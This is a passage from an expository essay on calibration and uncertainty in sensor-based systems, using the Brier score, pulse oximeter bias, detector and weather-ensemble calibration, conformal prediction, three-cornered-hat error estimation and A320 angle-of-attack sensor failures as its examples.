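Doubling these gives p² for a windy day and (1 − p)² for a calm one, which is the Brier score. The appendix to *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) has the same derivation, with the factor of 2 already in the costs.

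In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) trace the formula to 1966 work by Emir Shuford and others. They credit Mark Schervish with recognizing in 1989 that it describes an average over decisions with different costs. Schervish's result covers every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events, with some technical exceptions. These rules all average the same decision costs but differ in how they weight the values of c.

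The Brier score connects the correspondence standard with the pragmatic one. It measures how far a system's confidence is from what happened in the world, and half of it is the average loss from acting on that confidence across many possible decisions.

### What a single decision rewards

A single decision rewards much less than the average does. For the three imperfect programs, the average daily costs are as follows:

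| Cost of a false alarm, c | No instruments | Barometer | Overconfident barometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Average over all c | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.041 |

If c is always 0.3, a confidence of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9 both send the crew out, so the two barometer programs do equally well. Training a system on the results of this one decision would not penalize its confidence of 0.9. The overconfidence costs money only when c is between 0.5 and 0.9, and in that range the crew would be better off with the program that has no instruments.

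The percentage of correct answers, the most familiar measure of performance, also measures performance on a single decision. It treats false alarms and misses as equally bad, so c is 1/2. All three programs then get 90% of days right, though their Brier scores are 0.09, 0.05 and 0.082. Flores and colleagues had a language model classify the measures used in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning, fairness and health. The percentage correct was the most common measure at two of them, appearing in more than half of the papers, while fewer than 15% used the Brier score.

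An evaluator who sees a system's actions but not its stated confidence can still estimate its Brier score by varying the stakes. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses the fact that the cost at a given c depends only on whether confidence is above or below c. If the evaluator draws a new c at random each day and records whether the crew goes out, twice the average cost is an unbiased estimate of the Brier score. This estimate is noisier than one from the stated probabilities, so it needs a longer record.

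The derivation assumes that the crew takes the reported confidence at face value. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) states this as the condition that people set their thresholds optimally for their costs. A crew that has learned to read the overconfident program's 0.9 as 0.5 would avoid the extra cost. Flores and colleagues note that choosing the best threshold for a badly calibrated system amounts to recalibrating it.

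Researchers also disagree about which decisions belong in the average. Melissa Assel and others objected in 2017 that the Brier score counts thresholds no doctor would ever use. In the crane crew's case, if c always lies between 0.6 and 0.8, the program without instruments costs less than half as much as the overconfident one, yet the overconfident one gets the better Brier score. Flores and colleagues respond by averaging only over a plausible range of c, and *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) gives some thresholds more weight than others.

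The logarithmic score gives a decision the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains, so a decision at c = 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one at c = 0.5. This suits a system that must take precautions against rare instrument failures, where the right action can depend on whether the chance of failure is 1% or 0.1%. The choice of weights can also change which forecast scores better. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) reports two forecasts that the Brier and logarithmic scores rank in opposite orders, and finds no obvious reason to prefer any one strictly proper rule in general. When a system's users are known, their likely costs are a reason to prefer one rule. Otherwise the Brier score, which weights decisions equally, is a reasonable default, though using it still assumes something about what people will use the system for.

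### Should the stakes change the belief?

In these calculations, the stakes determine when to act but not how confident to be. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that stakes and confidence are harder to separate. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He concluded that making value judgements is part of a scientist's work.

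Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and leave the decisions to the people who will bear the consequences. The same hypothesis may matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single level of evidence could be right for all of them.

For a sensor program with several users, Jeffrey's reply seems right. Suppose the program's confidence in calm is 0.92, and the crew requires at least 0.9 because a gust could be fatal. The crew should go. If the program's designer had also worried about gusts and made it report 0.8, the crew would stay at home, because the designer and the crew had both allowed for the same danger. Lowering the number can also put other users at risk. An electricity company that needs a backup generator when the wind drops may start it once confidence in calm reaches 0.15.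 If the program's real confidence is 0.18 and it reports 0.10, the company will leave the generator off.

Rudner had anticipated part of this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.92. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about what that degree should be. His answer is convincing for a program that conditionalizes on its readings, but someone had to accept the program's assumptions before it could start.

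In 2000 Heather Douglas used this kind of point to extend Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. In one of her examples, from a study of the toxic chemical dioxin, pathologists classified the same slides of rat livers differently on different occasions. Someone had to decide what to count as a tumour before there was any evidence to calculate with. The pathologists could have recorded a probability for each slide, but nobody can do that for every choice. The engineer who builds the anemometer program has to decide whether to include jamming in the model, how many old gauges to examine to estimate how often they jam, and when to stop testing. These choices deserve more care if a crane crew depends on the result than if only kite flyers use it. The stakes then affect how much work goes into the estimate, but they still give no reason to shift it in a particular direction.

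Besanson (2026), in *Probabilistic Sensing, Deterministic Authority*, separates estimating a probability from deciding how to act on it in software that grants permissions. A model reads a document, such as a request to change a computer system, and scores how likely the document is to record an approval. A separate policy converts the score to "true", "false" or "unknown", and fixed rules then allow or deny the request, denying it if the result is "unknown". Neither of the two models in the experiment had calibrated scores, so Besanson could not set the thresholds directly from how harmful each kind of error would be, and instead fitted them on 150 examples to allow at most 1% false positives. Of 21,000 test decisions, 13 wrongly changed from "deny" to "allow", all because of three documents that contradicted themselves. The 1% limit is a judgement about stakes of the kind Rudner described,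 but it is set in the policy, so an administrator can change it without altering the model's scores.

### When the average hides a group

A *pulse oximeter* clips onto a finger and shines two wavelengths of light through it. Blood absorbs them differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, and the device estimates the *oxygen saturation* of arterial blood from the ratio of the two absorptions. The reference is a laboratory instrument's measurement of an arterial blood sample.

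At the University of Michigan Hospital, researchers compared 10,789 oximeter readings from January to July 2020 with blood samples taken within ten minutes. Doctors often regard a reading between 92% and 96% as acceptable. For readings in that range, the blood sample showed a saturation below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients (88 of 749) and 3.6% of those from White patients (99 of 2,778). In records from 178 other hospitals in 2014 and 2015, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%, respectively.

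Suppose a monitoring program learns from the Michigan measurements without information about skin colour. The true saturation was below 88% in 187 of the 3,527 cases where the oximeter read 92% to 96%, so the program should report a 5.3% chance of this whenever it gets a reading in that range. It is then perfectly calibrated on these cases as a whole, but 5.3% is less than half the true frequency for Black patients and about one and a half times the true frequency for White patients.

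*Calibration within groups* rules this out. It requires that for every group g and every reported confidence p,

P(Y = 1 | confidence = p, group = g) = p

A program that meets this condition would report 11.7% for the Black patients and 3.6% for the White patients. Its Brier score would be 0.0491, compared with 0.0502 for the program that reports 5.3% for everyone. The difference is small because the event is rare and most of the cases come from the larger group, so an engineer who looked only at this score might dismiss the improvement as negligible.

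The improvement looks bigger when the probabilities guide a decision. Suppose a nurse should order a blood test when the chance of dangerously low oxygen exceeds 8%. If the nurse uses 5.3% for everyone, the nurse orders no tests and misses all 187 cases. If the nurse uses the group figures, the nurse tests after every such reading from a Black patient and finds 88 of the cases. At this threshold, the total loss from false alarms and misses falls by 16%. The nurse still misses all 99 cases among White patients, so calibration within groups doesn't equalize mistakes between them. Doing better for both groups would take more resolution, from additional measurements or a better oximeter.

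Race is also a crude substitute for skin tone. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone directly with a handheld instrument in 903 intensive-care patients in England. They tested five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service had given to people with Covid-19 to use at home. Average readings were only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for patients with lighter skin. But home users were told to seek medical help at 94% or below, and many patients are close to that level, so a small difference can change the advice they get. Depending on the model, when the true saturation was 92% or less, the oximeters read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements for darker skin and in 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin. False alarms were less common for darker skin.

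In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, oximeters also missed low oxygen more often in Black children (9.6% of measurements) than in White children (5.8%). *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, which used records from US veterans' hospitals, found larger random and systematic errors in readings from Black patients. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount would correct only the systematic error. The evidence about harm is weaker. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of many studies, found it insufficient for firm conclusions, although patients with undetected low oxygen fairly consistently had worse outcomes.

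The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect pulse oximeter readings, and in January 2025 it issued draft recommendations for better testing, according to the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters*. Under the draft, manufacturers would test at least 150 people, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA's 2013 guidance called for only ten people, at least two of them with dark skin, and compliance was poor. Sleep Review describes a study in which only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 search terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour.

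The FDA's new recommendations were still a draft in October 2026, and they will not be binding even when finished. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists them among the agency's second-tier priorities for the coming fiscal year, so the agency will publish them if resources permit.

### Which groups?

An oximeter's readings can be grouped by skin tone, but also in many other ways, such as by whether the patient's fingers are cold or the battery is low. Choosing the groups raises the generality problem again, since in a group of one case only a confidence of 0 or 1 could match the frequency. In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and others proposed a compromise they called *multicalibration*, which requires approximate calibration in every group from a large collection that the designer specifies. The groups can overlap, as patients with dark skin and patients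 with cold fingers do. Each group still needs enough cases to estimate its frequency. Even with 749 measurements from Black patients, the Michigan figure of 11.7% had a 95% confidence interval from 8.5% to 16.0%, and two people with dark skin in a laboratory test would reveal very little.

Calibration can also be checked separately for each stage of a long task. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied language models working through tasks of up to 50 steps, and found that pooling the results from all stages could hide overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. They also show that calibrated confidence in each step isn't enough to determine how likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose a robot must complete ten steps, and its 95% confidence in each is well calibrated. If the failures are independent, the whole task succeeds about 60%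 of the time. If the steps always fail together, it succeeds 95% of the time, and if no two steps ever fail in the same attempt, it succeeds 50% of the time.

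## How well calibrated are AI systems that read sensors?

Driving scenes, like patients, fall into groups, such as foggy, dark and clear. Software that is well calibrated over a whole year can be badly calibrated in one of these conditions.

### Cameras in fog and darkness

An *object detector* draws boxes around the cars, people and other objects it finds in a camera image, and gives each box a confidence. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They measured *expected calibration error* (ECE) by sorting the boxes into bins by confidence and finding the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of boxes that were correct. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of boxes in each bin, so zero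 is the best possible score.

| Detector | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

Two other detectors from the YOLO family did about as well as YOLOv8n. Faster R-CNN and DETR were poorly calibrated even on clear days and got worse in every other condition. At night, no more than 35% of DETR's boxes were right for any type of object, so its calibration error of 0.58 must come mostly from overconfidence. The bad-weather scenes came from a different dataset, so some of the change may be due to different streets and cameras.

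The YOLO figures suggest that confidence fell along with accuracy, as it should. But ECE covers only the boxes a detector draws, so objects it misses don't affect the score. YOLOv8n found 49% of the buses on clear days and only 5 of 57 at night. The share of people it found fell from 45% to 25%, while its ECE improved slightly. A car that treated everything outside the boxes as empty road would be badly overconfident, even if its detector's confidence in the boxes was well calibrated.

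Boxes that nobody would use can also make ECE misleadingly low. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 boxes have a confidence of 1% and are right 1% of the time, while the other 1,000 have a confidence of 90% and are right 75% of the time. ECE is then only 0.015, although the boxes a driver would care about are overconfident by 15 percentage points.

### Weather forecasts

Many machine-learned weather systems express confidence through an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts for the same time made with slightly different starting conditions or versions of the model. If the forecasts for tomorrow's wind all lie between 5 and 7 metres per second, the system is more confident than if they range from 2 to 12. The *spread–skill ratio* is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by the typical error of their average. A ratio below 1 usually means overconfidence, because the forecasts are closer to one another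 than their average is to the actual weather.

*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) describes an ensemble built from Aardvark Weather, which forecasts directly from measurements by stations, ships, balloons and satellites. One network estimates the current state of the atmosphere from the measurements, and another moves that state forward a day at a time. The researchers made seven random variations of this estimate and ran each one forward seven times with random parts of the forecasting network switched off, giving 49 forecasts. They tested the system on 337 start dates in 2018.

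*HRRRCast* (2025) describes a regional forecasting system, and *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) describes a system that predicts rain from weather radar. The last column below converts each ratio into the share of outcomes that would fall within an interval meant to contain 90% of them, if the errors followed a bell curve.

| Forecast | Spread–skill ratio | Inside a "90%" interval |
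|---|---|---|
| Wind speed at stations (Almeida and colleagues) | 0.80–0.97 | 81–89% |
| Temperature at stations (Almeida and colleagues) | 0.84–0.93 | 83–87% |
| Current state of the atmosphere (Almeida and colleagues) | 0.60 | 68% |
| Regional weather (*HRRRCast*) | about 0.6 | 68% |
| Rain from radar (*Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching*) | 0.43 | 52% |

The station figures are fairly good, though the system was still overconfident at the extremes. The measured wind should be below all 49 forecasts in 2% of cases, but for forecasts made one day ahead, this happened in 6.6%.

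The third row matters most for beliefs based on sensors. Almeida and colleagues' system was much more overconfident about the weather now, which it inferred directly from instruments, than about the weather next week. On the same global grid, with a reanalysis used as the truth, its ratio was 1.03 one day ahead and 0.93 ten days ahead. *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers* (2025) also reports overconfidence at short range, which disappears by days five to ten.

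One explanation is that designers treat the starting state as known. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports ratios near 1 overall for its system, but too little spread from about one day to eight days ahead. It suggests that the missing uncertainty about the starting conditions may be responsible. HRRRCast's developers plan to vary the starting conditions for the same reason. Starting every ensemble member from one estimate of today's weather is a milder version of the mistake of setting the jamming probability to zero.

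Calibration also depends on which quantity is being forecast. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) created ensembles by making small random changes to the networks of four weather models. Ten days ahead, the ratios for individual places were between 0.94 and 1.11. For the average over the whole area, three of the four ensembles had ratios above 1.42, so their forecasts were far too uncertain, which checks of individual places alone would not have shown. Each changed network shifted its entire forecast in one direction, so averaging over many places did not cancel the shift.

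A low ratio of spread to error does not always mean that an ensemble needs more spread either, as *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) points out. Suppose a good ensemble has a spread of 1 metre per second and a typical error of 1, and its average forecast varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 4. A faulty program then doubles every forecast's distance from the long-term average wind. The spread rises to 2 and the typical error to √(4² + 1²) = 4.1, so the ratio is 0.49. Halving those distances corrects the fault and reduces the spread to 1.

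### Losing a satellite instrument

Almeida and colleagues also tested the system without data from IASI, a satellite instrument that measures infrared radiation from the atmosphere and had more influence on the system than any other source. The variance that came from the estimate of the current state rose by 66% to 84% over the first four days, as it should when the system has less data.

But that part was only 13% of the total variance one day ahead, and the part from the forecasting network fell slightly. The total variance changed by between −3% and +4%, so the system's intervals widened by at most 2%. If the forecasts became more than 2% worse, the intervals did not widen enough. Almeida and colleagues don't report how much the forecasts' accuracy changed, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the system's confidence should have changed.

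Withholding data is also an easier test than jamming an instrument. When data is withheld, the network receives the same signal as when a satellite has not passed over a place, so it has already learned what such a gap looks like. A jammed instrument keeps sending numbers, so its data has no such gap. Almeida and colleagues say that using their method to detect corrupted measurements would need further study.

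### Reading dials from photographs

People still read many factory dials by eye, but multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, could do it instead. *InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 such models on 2,922 tasks using photographs of pressure dials, oil gauges and other instruments at industrial sites. Even taking the best of five runs, the best model got both the number and the unit right on only 25.7% of the tasks that had an answer.

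Shen and colleagues also recorded whether each model was confident when it was right and unsure when it was wrong. They combined the results in an *F1 score*, which is high only if most confident answers are correct and most correct answers are confident. The best score was 51.8%. By the usual formula, a model that was right 25.7% of the time and always confident would score 41%, so the best model was weak at recognizing its own errors. The score treats confidence only as high or low, so it doesn't measure whether answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.

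Some of the photographs had no valid answer because something hid the pointer, the scale or the liquid surface. Confidence in any reading of these photographs should have been very low, but the models often reported a value anyway. When asked for the level in an oil gauge, many answered with stray letters and words such as "STOP". Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models relied on text in the scene instead of the gauge.

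These tests used general-purpose models and still images, and a system trained for the task might do much better. Video does not seem to solve the problem. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) showed versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 short videos of moving gauges and found that the models had limited ability to follow the needle and interpret the scale. Even the indication is uncertain for such models, because they have to infer the pointer's position from a photograph before they can infer the pressure.

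### Temperature scaling and ensembles

*Temperature scaling* corrects a network's confidence after training. An engineer divides the network's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities, and chooses the T that gives the best logarithmic score on labelled cases the network did not train on. For a yes-or-no question, dividing the raw score by T raises the odds to the power 1/T. If T is 2, a confidence of 0.95 (odds of 19 to 1) becomes 0.81 (odds of √19, or about 4.4, to 1).

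This procedure keeps cases in the same order for a yes-or-no question, so it can improve calibration but not resolution. In 2017 Chuan Guo and others found that modern image classifiers were often much more confident than accurate, and that temperature scaling removed most of the gap on images like those used in training. The correction may not hold for other images. If boxes scored 0.95 are right 81% of the time on clear days and 60% of the time in fog, a T fitted on clear days will still turn 0.95 into 0.81 in fog.

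An ensemble can become less confident when images are unfamiliar. Engineers train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and average their probabilities. If three networks give a blurred shape probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 of being a pedestrian, the ensemble's probability is 0.75. The networks tend to give similar probabilities for images like those in training and different ones for strange images, so the average becomes less extreme. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and others tested temperature scaling and ensembles on increasingly distorted images. Calibration worsened as the distortion grew, even after temperature scaling, but ensembles generally remained the best calibrated.

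Neither procedure helps much with a jammed gauge. Every network in the ensemble receives the same zero reading, and if none of them accounts for jamming, they will all predict calm air.

### Ninety-nine checked cases

*Conformal prediction* takes the predictions of any program and adds intervals with a guaranteed coverage. Suppose a program estimates the wind on a bridge from a gauge on a nearby mast. An engineer puts a trusted gauge on the bridge for 99 mornings and wants intervals that contain the true speed 90% of the time. The procedure is short:

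1. Record the size of the program's error on each of the 99 mornings.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest, say 1.8 metres per second, as the half-width of every future interval.

If the program then estimates 12 metres per second, the interval runs from 10.2 to 13.8.

The procedure works if the new morning is *exchangeable* with the checked ones, meaning that every order of the 100 mornings is equally likely. The new morning's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the true speed if the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest of the old ones, which happens for 90 of the 100 ranks. The coverage is therefore exactly 90% if no two errors are equal, and at least 90% otherwise.

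The errors do not have to follow a bell curve, and the program does not have to be accurate, though a poor program gets wide intervals. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) applies the same idea to language models, using 50 to 100 human-checked answers. In that setting, weaker models need larger sets of possible answers to reach the same coverage.

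The 90% guarantee is an average over all the sets of mornings the engineer might have checked, and the long-run coverage from any one set of 99 typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. The guarantee also averages over different kinds of morning. If gales blow on one morning in nine, the intervals could contain the true wind speed on 95% of other mornings and only 50% of mornings with gales, and the average would still be 90%. An engineer who cares about coverage in gales needs to check enough mornings with gales to calculate a separate half-width for them.

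### When the gauge drifts or jams

Suppose the bearings in the mast gauge wear out, so that the program's estimates drift down by 0.1 metres per second each month. The new errors are then not exchangeable with the old ones. If the errors originally followed a bell curve around zero, the intervals will contain the true speed about 71% of the time after a year and 29% after two years. The program will keep adding and subtracting 1.8, because the procedure never changes the half-width.

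The guarantee stops holding as soon as the gauge jams. If the program copies the stuck reading, its interval is 0 to 1.8 every morning. Where the wind is that light on one morning in ten, coverage falls from 90% to 10%.

The engineer could recalculate the half-width from the latest 99 errors, which would widen the intervals as the gauge drifts, but the trusted gauge would have to stay on the bridge. If the program instead forecasts tomorrow's wind and the engineer checks the forecasts against the mast gauge, a jam makes the result worse. After 99 readings of zero, a program that always forecasts zero has made 99 errors of zero, so the half-width shrinks to zero. The interval will contain the gauge's next reading but give no useful information about the wind.

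Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, show how much a change in conditions can matter for cameras. They used *conformal risk control*, a related procedure that limits an average loss, to choose how confident a detector must be before it keeps a box. They allowed it to miss 20% of the objects in an image on average. With 99 checked images, the procedure would choose the highest threshold that satisfies

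(99/100) × average share missed + 1/100 ≤ 0.20

so the detector could miss at most 19.2% on the checked images. The small margin plays the same part as the hundredth rank in the bridge example.

With a threshold that Taylor and colleagues set on clear days, the system missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night scenes brought misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, probably too many for a car that brakes for every detection. On a smaller set of scenes in fog, rain, snow and sand, separate thresholds met the limit with only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

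The car also needs a way to choose the right threshold. Taylor and colleagues tried to identify the weather from the camera alone, but their estimators could not isolate fog.

### Estimating accuracy without answers

Engineers often lack correct answers to check a system against when conditions have changed. No method, including averaging the system's confidence, can reliably estimate its accuracy from the new inputs alone after an arbitrary distribution shift.

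A program might report calm at 100 remote stations because all their gauges read zero. The gauges may work and the air may be calm everywhere, so that the program is right every time, or the gauges may all have jammed while the wind blows everywhere, so that it is always wrong. The inputs are the same in both cases, so any method that estimates the program's accuracy from inputs alone must give the same estimate in both. That estimate will be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of the two cases. More readings would not help, because they could also be the same in both.

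Inputs alone can show that something has changed, but not whether the change affects performance. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, the YOLO11m detector scored as well in fog as on clear days on a standard measure of detection, although the fog altered the images. At night its score fell by more than half.

An engineer can get further by assuming that something has stayed the same. One such assumption, *covariate shift*, is that the mix of inputs has changed but the chance of each answer given an input has not. Take the earlier camera, whose "road clear" reports were right 99% of the time in dry weather and 85% in rain. If its rain sensor shows that 40% of this winter's reports came in rain, its accuracy should be

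0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.934

The engineer has used no new answers. But the method doesn't work for snow if the old records contain none, and it fails if the lens is scratched, because a clear-looking image is then weaker evidence of a clear road.

Under *label shift*, the world has changed but the sensor responds to each state of the world as before. Suppose a program reports calm on 95% of calm days and 10% of windy ones. If it now reports calm on 27% of days, the share of calm days q must satisfy

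0.95q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.27

so q is 0.20, and the program is right on 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 90% = 91% of days. A jam violates this assumption, because the gauge no longer responds to the wind. If the program reported calm every day, the equation would give q = 1.06, which is impossible, so the engineer would know that something was wrong. A fault that raised the reports of calm to only 60% would give a believable answer of 0.59 and no warning.

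The engineer could instead assume a limit on how much conditions have changed. *Total variation distance* is the most that any event's probability differs between the old and new conditions. If this distance is at most 0.05, the bridge intervals still have at least 85% coverage. But the distance depends on the true wind speeds as well as the readings, so the engineer cannot establish it from readings alone. Taylor and colleagues note that it is unknown in practice.

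The anemometer program also needed its designer's assumptions to flag a possible jam. A designer with more than one instrument can assume that they rarely fail in the same way. Under that assumption, a disagreement between them is evidence about their accuracy.

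## What can comparing sensors show when no reference is at hand?

When two wind gauges on the same mast disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With a third gauge, an engineer can work out how large each gauge's errors typically are without knowing the true wind speed, if the three gauges' errors are independent.

Clockmakers use this method because they often have no better clock to compare with. They call it the *three-cornered hat*, and *SimpleClock* (2026), which describes a satellite-steered clock for astronomical instruments, traces it to 1974 work by Gray and Allan. Call the gauges A, B and C, the true wind T, and the three errors a, b and c. Gauge A then reads T + a and gauge B reads T + b, so subtracting one from the other removes the wind:

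A − B = (T + a) − (T + b) = a − b

The *variance* of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. If two errors are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. Three gauges therefore give three equations for three unknowns:

- Var(A − B) = Var(a) + Var(b)
- Var(A − C) = Var(a) + Var(c)
- Var(B − C) = Var(b) + Var(c)

Adding the two equations that contain a, subtracting the other and halving the result gives

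Var(a) = [Var(A − B) + Var(A − C) − Var(B − C)] / 2

Suppose the variances of the differences over many readings are 5 for A and B, 10 for A and C, and 13 for B and C. The error variance of A is then (5 + 10 − 13) / 2 = 1. The same calculation gives 4 for B and 9 for C, so the gauges have typical errors of 1, 2 and 3 metres per second. *A new approach to the assessment of stochastic errors* (2013) explains how astronomers can compare catalogues of radio source positions in the same way.

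The method needs a lot of data. If the errors follow bell curves, 100 independent sets of readings give an estimate of A's error variance with a standard error of about 0.7, nearly as large as the variance of 1 that the engineer wants to measure. *KLTS* (2019) works out confidence intervals for such estimates. It also shows that noise in the device that compares two clocks adds half the noise's variance to each clock's estimated variance. Multiplying A − B by A − C and averaging the products removes this noise if separate devices measure the two differences.

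Earth scientists use a related method called *triple collocation* to compare satellites, buoys and computer models, whose scales may differ. If gauge B registers only half of every change in the wind, A − B still contains half the wind, and the simple subtraction fails. Triple collocation uses *covariances*, which measure how far two quantities rise and fall together:

Var(a) = Var(A) − Cov(A, B) × Cov(A, C) / Cov(B, C)

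If the wind itself has a variance of 16, A's readings have a variance of 17. With all gauges on the same scale, every covariance is 16, and the formula gives 17 − 16 × 16 / 16 = 1. If B registers only half of each change, the covariances that involve B fall to 8, and the result is still 17 − 8 × 16 / 8 = 1. However, the engineer has to choose one source to set the scale for the other two, and if that source's scale is wrong, theirs will be wrong too.

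### When two gauges share an error

Now suppose B and C stand behind the same pole, which disturbs the air at both and gives their errors a covariance of 3. Each gauge is as accurate as before, but part of the shared error cancels when the engineer subtracts one reading from the other. The variance of B − C falls from 13 to 4 + 9 − 2 × 3 = 7, while the variances of the other two differences don't change.

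| Gauge | Real error variance | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when B and C share error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 6 |

The estimates reverse the order of the best and second-best gauges. In general, the method subtracts the covariance between two gauges' errors from the estimated error variance of each, and adds it to that of the third.

This mistake affects any estimate that relies on the results. An engineer who combines A and B, weighting each by one over its estimated variance, would give B four-fifths of the weight when it should have one-fifth. The engineer would expect the combined reading to have an error variance of 0.8, but the actual variance would be 0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 4 = 2.6, which is worse than the variance of 1 from using A alone.

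Sometimes the result is obviously wrong. If the covariance were 5 instead of 3, the estimated variance for B would be −1, and a variance cannot be negative. *A new approach to the assessment of stochastic errors* warns that correlated data often make the method fail in this way. But too few readings can also produce a negative estimate, and a covariance of 3 gives three plausible estimates.

Shared error is also common. *Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation* (2021), a study of ocean current data, notes that three sources of information nearly always cover different areas or scales, so at least two of them are likely to have correlated errors. For example, a buoy and a satellite may both register a squall that is too small for a computer model to represent. Their readings then share an error when judged against the average wind over the model's grid square.

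A fourth gauge helps, but less than one might hope. If the errors of A, B, C and D are all independent, the engineer can split the gauges into two pairs in any of three ways, and the variances of the two differences will always add up to the same total. Suppose D is as good as A, and B and C still share their error:

| Pairs | Variances of the differences | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 5 + 10 | 15 |
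| A with C, B with D | 10 + 5 | 15 |
| A with D, B with C | 2 + 7 | 9 |

The total of 9 shows that some of the gauges share errors. In the true explanation, B and C have a covariance of 3, and the error variances of A, B, C and D are 1, 4, 9 and 1. But the numbers fit just as well if A and D have a covariance of 3 and the variances are 4, 1, 6 and 4. More readings from these gauges would not show which explanation is true. The engineer has to find out how the gauges were built, mounted and calibrated, and might then notice the pole.

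An error that all the gauges share, such as one from the same faulty wind tunnel, cancels out of every difference between their readings. *SimpleClock* similarly warns that its three clocks may all receive the same error from a satellite or the atmosphere. Only a comparison with an outside reference could reveal such an error.

### Two frozen sensors against a working one

The A320 airliner has three *angle-of-attack sensors*, small vanes that turn with the airflow to measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls, so the flight computers normally stop pilots from reaching such an angle.

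On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an A320, left Perpignan in France for end-of-lease checks. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011) describes the investigation by France's air accident bureau, the BEA, where David and Sartorius both worked. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze during the cruise.

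Albright (2016), in *Case study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*, quotes the BEA's finding that these sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both angles were normal for cruising, and the monitoring system gave no warning because the sensors had stuck at about the same time and at nearly the same angle.

Later the crew decided to demonstrate the stall protection. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the manufacturer's manual required an altitude of at least 10,000 feet for this check, but the crew slowed at about 3,000 feet. They waited for the computers to intervene, but the protection depended on the frozen sensors and never activated. But the stall warning sounded, which showed that the third sensor was working. The crew then lost control, and all seven people on board died. The sensors were only part of the cause. The crew had no training for this kind of flight, and the captain didn't correct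 the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, which the automatic system had moved to its full nose-up position.

An incident six years later shows how a computer can reject the only good sensor. *Interim Report* (2015), by Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU, concerns an A321 that was climbing away from Bilbao with 109 people on board. The A321 is in the same family as the A320. The A321's computers compare each sensor with the average of all three and reject any that differs by more than a set amount. They use only sensors 1 and 2 as long as both pass.

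Suppose two of three angle sensors are stuck at 4.5 degrees and the third correctly reads 1.5. The average is 3.5, so each stuck sensor is 1 degree away from it and the working sensor is 2 degrees away. When two of three sensors give the same reading, the third is always twice as far from the average as they are, whether it is right or wrong.

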